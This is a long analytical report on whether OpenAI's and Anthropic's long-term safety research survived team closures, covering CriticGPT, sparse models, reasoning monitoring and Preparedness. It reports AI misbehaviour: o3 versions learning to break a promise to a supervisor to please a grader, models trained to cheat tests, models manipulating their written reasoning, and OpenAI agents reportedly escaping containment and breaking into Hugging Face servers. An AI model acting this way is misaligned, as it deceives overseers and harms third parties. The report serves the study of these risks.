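By then OpenAI had hired someone for much of the same work. In June 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said he would lead a new team called Strategic Futures, which would work on OpenAI's policy for frontier AI and its internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Awesome Capital's *OpenAI Taps Trump's Former AI Adviser For New Strategy Role* (2026) quoted Ball's list of subjects, which included catastrophic risk, the labour market, relations between labs and governments, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI. Brundage's researchers had covered much of that list.

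Policy work had also spread beyond the policy staff. 智东西 reported in *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026) that several of OpenAI's technical researchers said they took part in it. This partly supports the company's claim that work can continue after a team closes, but it does not show that these researchers took over Brundage's or Achiam's projects.

OpenAI was still interested in policy, but it may have wanted something different from the work. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026) presents Ball's appointment as preparation for selling shares to the public. A team that drafts proposals for legislation, under a leader who knows Washington, could benefit OpenAI indirectly by improving its relations with government. But Kwon, to whom Ball reports, said he wanted Ball to "pressure-test and shape our thinking", which is closer to what Brundage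 did for the executives. Ball had also publicly criticised the AI industry, so OpenAI did not simply pick a loyal advocate.

### How far product value explains the closures

AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment had about as little product value as any team at OpenAI, and OpenAI closed both, as the commercial-demand explanation predicts. That explanation accounts less well for OpenAI's motive, because closing them saved almost no money. Mission Alignment had seven people, while OpenAI already had about 1,700 employees in October 2024, The Obsolete Newsletter reported, and had just raised $6.6 billion.

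OpenAI also breaks up teams that have products. In April 2026 it divided its OpenAI for Science group among other research teams, according to *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Departs as Science Division Is Merged*. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) records that in August it dissolved Preparedness, which handled catastrophic risks from its frontier models. Breaking up a team is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI saw no product value in its work.

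When OpenAI broke up the science group, the people behind Prism, one of its products, moved together to the team that makes Codex, the company's coding tool. When it broke up AGI Readiness, the economists also moved together, while OpenAI split their colleagues among other teams. In both cases, the people who stayed together were those most clearly useful to the business. Two reorganisations are limited evidence, but they suggest that commercial value affects which work survives a closure more than it affects which teams close.

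Dependence on a single leader explains only one of the closures. AGI Readiness ended when Brundage left, and when Achiam left, OpenAI announced no successor for his futurist role. But OpenAI had closed Mission Alignment while Achiam was still there, and kept him in a job without his team. The wider upheaval around both closures doesn't explain much either, because OpenAI has reorganised so often since 2023 that almost any closure would have coincided with a funding round, a change of corporate form or a run of resignations.

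OpenAI may also have found the teams' work embarrassing. A group paid to ask whether the company is ready for AGI, or is keeping to its mission, can reach conclusions that hurt it with investors. Both Brundage and Cunningham complained about limits on what they could publish, a year apart and under different managers. But Brundage published his verdict while he was still an employee, after Altman had commented on a draft, and OpenAI offered to fund his next project. This suggests that silencing him was not the company's main aim, though it may still prefer that such criticism come from outside.

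Brundage thought commercial incentives encourage some safety work, but he did not expect them to be enough for risks that are ambiguous, new, spread across society, or unlikely but very severe. His team existed largely to study such risks. The only part of the team known to have survived is its research on how AI affects work, a subject customers and governments already ask about.

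## Did OpenAI's long-term safety research end when the teams did?

Some of the research continued. The Superalignment team's work on training AI to criticise other AI's answers led to a code reviewer in OpenAI's coding product. The team's interpretability research went on as a small project with no evident product. Its third line of research, using weak models to supervise stronger ones, has no clear successor at OpenAI.

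Two Superalignment papers came out in June 2024, weeks after the team was closed. They are poor evidence that the work survived, because the team did most of the research before the closure. Leike is an author of both, although he had left by the time they came out. What some of the other authors did next is better evidence.

### Model-written critiques became a product

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) addressed RLHF's reliance on human raters' ability to spot a model's mistakes. The team trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique ChatGPT's code. To get reliable training examples, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

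Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones 63 percent of the time for errors that ChatGPT had made itself. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with it reported fewer false bugs than it did alone and caught a similar number of real ones.

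This research was close to a product from the start. Almost all the code came from OpenAI's RLHF pipeline, and the company was starting to build similar models into that pipeline, according to its *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

Maja Trębacz, who worked on CriticGPT, later worked on a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) says that CriticGPT shaped the team's methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The new reviewer can read the whole code base and run the code. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every one inside the company. When it left a comment, the programmer changed the code 52.7 percent of the time.

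Its designers wanted it to comment only when the comment was worth a programmer's time:

value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with an 80 percent chance of being right saves an average of 48 − 5 − 2 = 41 minutes. With a 10 percent chance, the average is 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that the reviewer would miss some more bugs as a result. That makes sense for a product people can switch off, but is less obviously right for catching sabotage by an AI, where one missed flaw could matter more than many false alarms.

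The work therefore counts as absorbed, though its aims shifted. Trębacz and colleagues wrote that it "is not about preparing for a distant future". Part of the old question remains, because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code and could learn to get around its own checks. They watch for this by comparing how programmers respond to the reviewer's comments. Comments on code written entirely by Codex led to a change 46 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for human code. They took this as a sign that the reviewer still works on its own model's output, but admitted they had no clean way to measure it. Trębacz (2025) still presented the reviewer as a form of scalable oversight in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*.

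### Interpretability continued without a product

The other June 2024 paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues), describes an attempt to break GPT-4's internal activity into parts people could recognise. That activity is a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely stands for a single idea. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of candidate features and learns to rebuild the list from only a few of them at a time. If it succeeds, a feature may correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a turn of phrase.

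The team's largest autoencoder had 16 million features but still missed a good deal of what GPT-4 was using. When the researchers replaced part of GPT-4's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Leo Gao, who led that project, then tried to build models that would be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights (the strengths of the connections in the network) to zero. Only about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero in the sparsest models, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

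They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could while it still performed well. The remaining "circuit" was about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a string had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another detected whether it was single or double, and a later part of the network copied that information to the end of the string.

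The researchers also used a circuit to predict a failure. One model measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal and cause an error. It did, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a tidy diagram, but the tasks were very simple, and three circuits took about a researcher-day each.

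This research is hard to explain by product value. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues thought sparse models were unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They hoped to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, or to train sparse models that mimic a larger one on a narrow matter such as deception. OpenAI was still funding this work a year and a half after it closed the team. That counts against the commercial-demand explanation, but a paper with six authors is a small exception.

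OpenAI released the models, so others can continue the work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used a sparse coding model from this work to test whether single weights have meanings that people can describe, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones do. It is unclear whether OpenAI still funds work on sparse models.

### The automated researcher outlived weak-to-strong research

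No later result from OpenAI clearly continues the weak-to-strong experiment. This line of research has probably stopped, although the researchers may have continued it without publishing. The problem it addressed is still unsolved. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment and said the company has no satisfactory theory of it.

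Superalignment's larger plan, to build an automated alignment researcher, has done better. Pachocki listed building an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, under the first of OpenAI's three priorities. But the purpose is now much wider than alignment. He also wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on AI that improves AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The automated researcher was a safety project with no market in 2023, but by 2026 it overlapped with the company's main competitive effort, so its survival is weak evidence that OpenAI protects long-term safety work for its own sake.

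The idea has spread to Anthropic too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks can measure, while Superalignment focused mainly on work that people could not reliably judge.

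### Monitoring written reasoning

OpenAI's largest later bet on checking its models was monitoring their written reasoning, which did not come from Superalignment's published research. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can search those steps for signs of deception or cheating. This works best if training never rewards or punishes the reasoning itself, because a model under that pressure might learn to write harmless-looking steps. Pachocki said that OpenAI has tried to follow this rule, and that it hid the reasoning from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, partly to protect the reasoning from such pressure. A secondary, commercial reason was to stop others from training their own models on it.

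OpenAI's researchers use monitoring during training to study how new models behave outside the situations they were trained on. Monitoring also shaped the design of a product. But Pachocki said that OpenAI can rely on it less and less. He said models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. He expected AI progress to be limited more and more by how far monitoring can be trusted. If he is right, long-horizon monitoring research will become a condition for releasing products, much as Aschenbrenner predicted for alignment in general.

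Pachocki also observed that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment had been "very intertwined with general AI progress", and gave RLHF and reasoning monitoring as examples. That may be true of alignment research in general, but it may also reflect which research OpenAI chose to expand, since work that departs from its main models, such as the work on sparse models, has had less chance to produce results.

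### Does a model follow its grader or its developer?

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. The grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so a model that has learned to seek high scores looks like one that has learned the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. It was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception.

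They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leaders prefer another. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used the first style:

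grader gap = rate in the copy whose grader prefers the style − rate in the copy whose grader dislikes it

If the first copy used the style 70 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the model followed the leaders instead. The documents have to give the grader and the leaders conflicting preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes might infer that everyone else likes it too.

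Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Over 14 coding tests, the gap tended to grow as training went on. They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
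|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

To check the method, they also tried it on a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. That model's average gap on coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

The numbers come from versions of o3 that had no safety training, not from the model that customers used. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it weakens the case that all such training has this effect.

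*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a companion post on OpenAI's blog, recommended checking models for reward-seeking during training. It did not report that OpenAI does so before a release. Customers would care about the result, since a coding model that aims to pass tests can leave them with broken software. But growing model capability explains the study at least as well as its value to customers does, because researchers could now measure, in a real training run, a risk they had once discussed in theory.

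Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six others, followed in December with a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, had suggested that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The framework has no evident product use, but OpenAI had only a small part in it. One of the seven authors works there, and the post credits the research agenda to Apollo's authors alone.

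### How many people still work on it?

Author lists are the best public evidence of staffing, but they are rough because they don't show whether an author spent a week or a year on a project.

| Later work | Authors at OpenAI | Author carried over from the June 2024 papers | Known use in training or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviewer, 2025 | 6, with the rest of the Codex team | Trębacz | part of Codex, checks OpenAI's own code |
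| Sparse models, November 2025 | 6 | Gao | none |
| Reward-seeking, July 2026 | 2 of 8 | Nitishinskaya | none reported |
| Spread of traits, December 2026 | 1 of 7 | none | none reported |

The work with a product has the most people working on it, as the commercial-demand explanation predicts. At least one researcher from the old team stayed with each of the first three projects after the team closed.

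OpenAI also has an Alignment team, which started a blog in December 2025. The first post, *Hello World*, advertised jobs on that team and on Safety Systems, and promised to share work that would otherwise have gone unpublished. In *Announcing*, a post about the launch, a researcher who had joined the Alignment team in January 2025 wrote that they had found more safety research inside the company than they expected, and that much of it had nowhere to be published. The blog was still active in late November 2026.

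Some of OpenAI's published safety research could be used directly in commercial models. In one 2026 experiment, the company mixed a small amount of data about beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, into a model's broader training. The model improved on dozens of tests, including tests for deception and for cheating to gain reward.

Because of the blog, an increase in published alignment research after December 2025 could mean that OpenAI is doing more of it or only publishing more. The publications also leave out projects that managers rejected and those that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal. They do not give any safety team's compute budget either, so they cannot show whether OpenAI is still turning down requests for processors.

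## Did OpenAI's safety teams tied to product launches fare better?

OpenAI's safety teams tied to product launches lasted longer than the teams with nothing to sell, and OpenAI kept finding new people to run them, but they lost much of what independence they had. The best comparison is Preparedness, the team that tested new models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's own rules barred it from selling a frontier model without those tests, so if product value protects a team, Preparedness should have been the best protected in the company.

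### How the tests worked

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023 as part of its contribution to a British summit on AI safety. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, was the team's first head. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the team would cover everything from the company's next models to systems with AGI-level abilities, so its remit included long-term work as well as launches.

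Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required the team to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act without human direction. In cybersecurity, a medium model might more than double an attacker's speed on key tasks. A high one could, without human help, find valuable flaws in well-defended systems and show how to exploit them. A critical one could build working attacks on any software.

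Each model got two ratings in each area. The first was for the worst the testers could get the model to do without safeguards, if necessary by training it for a particular misuse. The second was for the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if the second rating was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. So if a model's first rating was high because it could break into well-defended systems, OpenAI might still sell it if safeguards such as restricting it to trusted users brought the second rating down to medium.

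The team would report every month to the company's leaders, its board and a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company, but the team could not block a launch. The chief executive, or someone acting for him, made the decisions, could do so without the advisory group, and could be overruled only by the board.

OpenAI rewrote these rules in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025):

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
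|---|---|---|
| Areas tracked | cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | low, medium, high, critical | high and critical |
| Condition for release | medium or lower after safeguards | a high model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
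| Condition for further development | high or lower after safeguards | development of a critical model stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Under the new version, every frontier model went through automated tests before release, and the advisory group could ask for slower studies by human experts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, found the structure more sensible but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

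OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not meet the new definition of severe harm, which was thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023 the company held a contest to find risks it might have overlooked, and about 70 percent of the entrants stressed persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and its investigations of misuse instead.

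In its 2023 framework, OpenAI also promised a "dedicated team" for this work. The main text of the 2025 version does not repeat that promise. It describes reports to the Safety Advisory Group but does not name a team that writes them.

### Who ran Preparedness

Mądry led the team for about nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning and gave the team to Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, with Tejal Patwardhan managing it day to day. Candela gave up the post in spring 2025 to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. The newsletter Obsolete, which reported Candela's move, quoted a former senior employee as saying that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

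An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group, led by Sandhini Agarwal, oversaw all governance of that work. The spokesperson said this sixteen months before the dispute over whether the preparedness team still existed.

Being tied to launches did not guarantee thorough testing either. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, though a spokesperson suggested this description was unfair. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. When every launch depends on a team, the team has steady work, but the company also has a reason to want that work done quickly.

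### The merger of July 2026

Safety Systems, the wider group responsible for making OpenAI's products safe, also changed leaders several times. Johannes Heidecke took over from Lilian Weng in 2024, and his job included the preparedness tests. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, relayed a Wired report that Heidecke was leaving after a reorganisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent head. Stan counted the reorganisation as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

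OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) contains a good argument for such a merger, although it does not discuss the reorganisation. OpenAI wrote that testing and developing capable models inside the company had become riskier, so it was applying alignment methods at more stages of training. Safety staff cannot do that from outside the research organisation. The drawback is that one executive is now responsible for both progress on new models and the evidence that might delay them.

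### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin's summary of the report (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, said it made the change to streamline the company.

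OpenAI denied this on 18 August, when a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

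Neither side disputes that OpenAI divided the work by subject. They may disagree only about what counts as a team. Three subject leaders who report to the same executive could be running one team or three. It would help to know whether Preparedness still had its own head, budget and meetings, but OpenAI's reply named nobody between the subject leaders and Jain. The OECD's entry presents the team's dissolution as settled, but OpenAI denies it.

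The division matters because some risks cross subjects. OpenAI's three leaders match the three areas in the 2025 framework, but that framework also warned that a model with strong cyber skills that could act alone for long periods might get past the company's own containment and monitoring, and so undermine its control of every other risk. Agents escaped containment in the Hugging Face case. The 2023 framework had given Preparedness the job of looking for risks outside the listed areas, and the spokesperson did not say who does that now. Jain or the alignment researchers may, but a specialist in biological weapons is unlikely to.

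### Testing after the reported closure

On 7 August, about a week after the reported closure, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it confirmed a critical rating for Astra, the first for any of its models. Glaese presented the finding to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

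The tests behind the rating, described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), were substantial. Astra first scored 100 percent on a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, the testers built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried it on a hardened browser, and it escaped the protective barrier and ran commands on the underlying computer.

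The testers also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in. They gave models the hardest hacking tasks from the evaluation in which it happened and planted tempting targets in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went after the targets in 56 percent of tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and graded the test itself.

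OpenAI accepted long delays and heavy compute use to safeguard models it was about to sell. After the break-in, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much compute as the model activity being monitored. This figure is not comparable with the fifth of its compute that OpenAI pledged to Superalignment, because it is a share of the monitored activity, not of all OpenAI's compute. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it was putting more compute into understanding how its systems reason. This fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that labs will invest in alignment as powerful products get closer.

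OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, eleven days after it first said that Astra might have reached that level. Smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls. OpenAI says that it met new security requirements before restarting the large run, which may satisfy its rule about halting development, though OpenAI itself wrote the requirements and decided that it had met them.

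### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson had one of the safety jobs closest to launches. He led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, 秦 reported. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic in early October 2026.

Robinson objected to OpenAI's method of "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (TechCrunch, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). He blamed the company's culture more than any particular rule, and said so again on American public radio (Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech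 culture*). OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures.

OpenAI wanted Robinson's reports and kept publishing them. In the reported passages, he did not complain that the company had closed his team or stopped his reports, as the leaders of long-horizon research might have. If he is right, a safety team can have steady work and take part in every launch without making the company careful enough.

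### Three dismissals

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's departure.

OpenAI said it had investigated the three researchers and found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI did not say what the information was.

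The researchers denied any misconduct in an open letter on 8 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reported that they sent it to several oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group. They said the affair had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three because they put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

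Joshua Achiam, the former chief futurist, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, 秦 reported, but he said the kind of information mattered a great deal. Without knowing what kind of information was shared, outsiders can't tell a serious leak from a routine exchange with an evaluator.

Chan connects Korbak and Balesni with outside evaluation and monitoring, not with Preparedness, so the dismissals are weak evidence about that team. The dismissals matter more for independent checks on OpenAI, because METR can investigate an incident properly only if employees feel able to talk to it.

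### Does product value protect the work but not the team?

OpenAI's record fits this better than the simpler idea that product value protects teams. Even by the Financial Times' account, Preparedness lasted 33 months, compared with ten for Superalignment and about sixteen for Mission Alignment. When Mądry, Weng and Heidecke left their posts, OpenAI named successors. It closed the Superalignment team after Sutskever and Leike left, even though, according to Obsolete, another co-founder, John Schulman, led alignment work until he left in August 2024. It closed AGI Readiness when Brundage left. The company could manage without separate teams for long-term research, but it needed people to test its next model.

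One weakness of this idea is that OpenAI largely decides for itself which tests a release requires. Its framework included persuasion tests in 2023, but OpenAI had dropped them by 2025. If "work needed for release" means whatever tests the company still runs, the claim that such work survives is true by definition and explains nothing. Outside rules can set some of the required tests, and OpenAI has begun to match its practices to laws in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026).

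Product value also doesn't fully explain why testing grew so much in August 2026. Until that summer, much of the danger had been hypothetical. Then OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and its next model proved able to attack well-defended systems. Growing capability would lead to more testing, but so would commercial demand, since few customers would trust a company whose agents might break into their servers. The delay to Astra is therefore poor evidence for which of the two caused the increase.

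The duties furthest from any launch would be a better test of whether the survival of safety work depends on its product value. In 2023 Preparedness was also supposed to forecast dangers and search for kinds of risk that nobody had listed. If survival does depend on product value, those duties should fade while the launch tests continue. OpenAI has named leaders for the three listed areas and published detailed results for Astra, but it has not said who now does the forecasting.

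## Why has Anthropic kept funding interpretability since 2021?

Anthropic began its interpretability research because its founders thought it would make powerful AI safer. The company then funded the work for about four years before the methods helped check a model it was about to sell. Product value explains little of that early funding, though it may explain more of the spending since 2025.

### Chris Olah's move from OpenAI

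Chris Olah began studying the inner workings of neural networks at Google and continued at OpenAI, according to Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Olah wanted to explain a whole network by finding its parts and working out how they fit together, an approach now called mechanistic interpretability. He started with networks that recognise images, where some neurons responded to a single nameable thing, such as a wheel or a car. Researchers could also see how one neuron used another. The car detector, for example, looked for wheels underneath the car. His group also studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to captions. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said they found neurons in CLIP of a kind that scientists had previously seen only in people.

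In early 2021 Olah left OpenAI with Amodei, its former vice-president of research, to found Anthropic. At least eleven OpenAI employees left to join the new company, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the founders made interpretability "a central part of the new company's direction" and turned it towards language models. He wrote this four years later, but documents from the time support it. When it announced its first $124 million in funding, Anthropic (2021) listed tools for interpreting models among its research aims and "Circuit-Based Interpretability" among its team's earlier work. Amodei said then that he expected the company to "concentrate on research in the immediate term".

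OpenAI continued interpretability research, as Leo Gao's later work there shows, but several of the people most committed to it had left the company. OpenAI's 2025 paper on sparse models had six authors, while Anthropic's main interpretability papers of 2023 and 2024 had 24 and 26.

### Superposition

The method that worked on images soon proved harder to apply to language models, because most of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

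Their explanation was superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept its own combination of neurons. Suppose, in an invented example, that a network has two neurons and needs three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Spiders | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Soccer | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 takes part in all three concepts, so looking at it alone reveals little. The network can still distinguish the concepts. To check for Texas, it multiplies each neuron's activity by the number in the Texas row, adds the results, and sets the total to zero if it is negative. A text about Texas gets 1, while a text about spiders gets −0.5, which becomes zero.

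This fails when concepts occur together. A text about both Texas and spiders scores only 0.5 for each, and if all three concepts are present, they cancel out and the network loses them all. Superposition is therefore useful only if most concepts are absent most of the time, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an independent study, also argues. Real text meets that condition because a typical sentence involves very few of the concepts a model represents.

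Bricken and colleagues first tried to build networks that had no superposition, by forcing very few neurons to be active at once. It did not give them readable neurons, and they used a small calculation to show why. Imagine a single neuron and four equally common concepts, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for one concept only, the network gets that word right and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two concepts, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. (OpenAI's later sparse models limit the connections between neurons instead.)

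### Sparse autoencoders

The team turned to untangling ordinary networks after training, using the sparse autoencoders that OpenAI later applied to GPT-4. An autoencoder takes the network's activity x at some point, gives every feature i a strength fᵢ of zero or more, and tries to rebuild the activity from the features' directions dᵢ and a constant b:

rebuilt x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

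loss = (distance between x and rebuilt x)² + λ × (sum of each fᵢ × the length of dᵢ)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction. The second charges for every active feature, and λ sets the price.

In the example above, suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions, each of length 1, and that b is zero. A text about Texas produces the activity (1, 0). The autoencoder can rebuild this perfectly with a strength of 1 for Texas, or with 2 for Texas, 1 for spiders and 1 for soccer, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the answer that uses only the Texas direction.

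In practice the autoencoder also has to learn the directions, which come without labels. To label a feature, researchers or another AI model look at the texts that activate it most strongly and work out what those texts have in common.

### From a toy network to Claude

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues tried this on a one-layer network with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its activity and mainly studied one that split the neurons into 4,096 features. The network was far too simple to be useful. Templeton and colleagues wrote that a major worry at the time was that the method might not scale to the best models and so contribute nothing practical to safety.

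Eight months later, the researchers applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. They trained autoencoders of three sizes. Some features, which they called dead, never responded to anything in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Features in the autoencoder | Share that were dead | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
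| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

Amodei later wrote that the team had found more than 30 million features, but the number in use is closer to 12 million. He also thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

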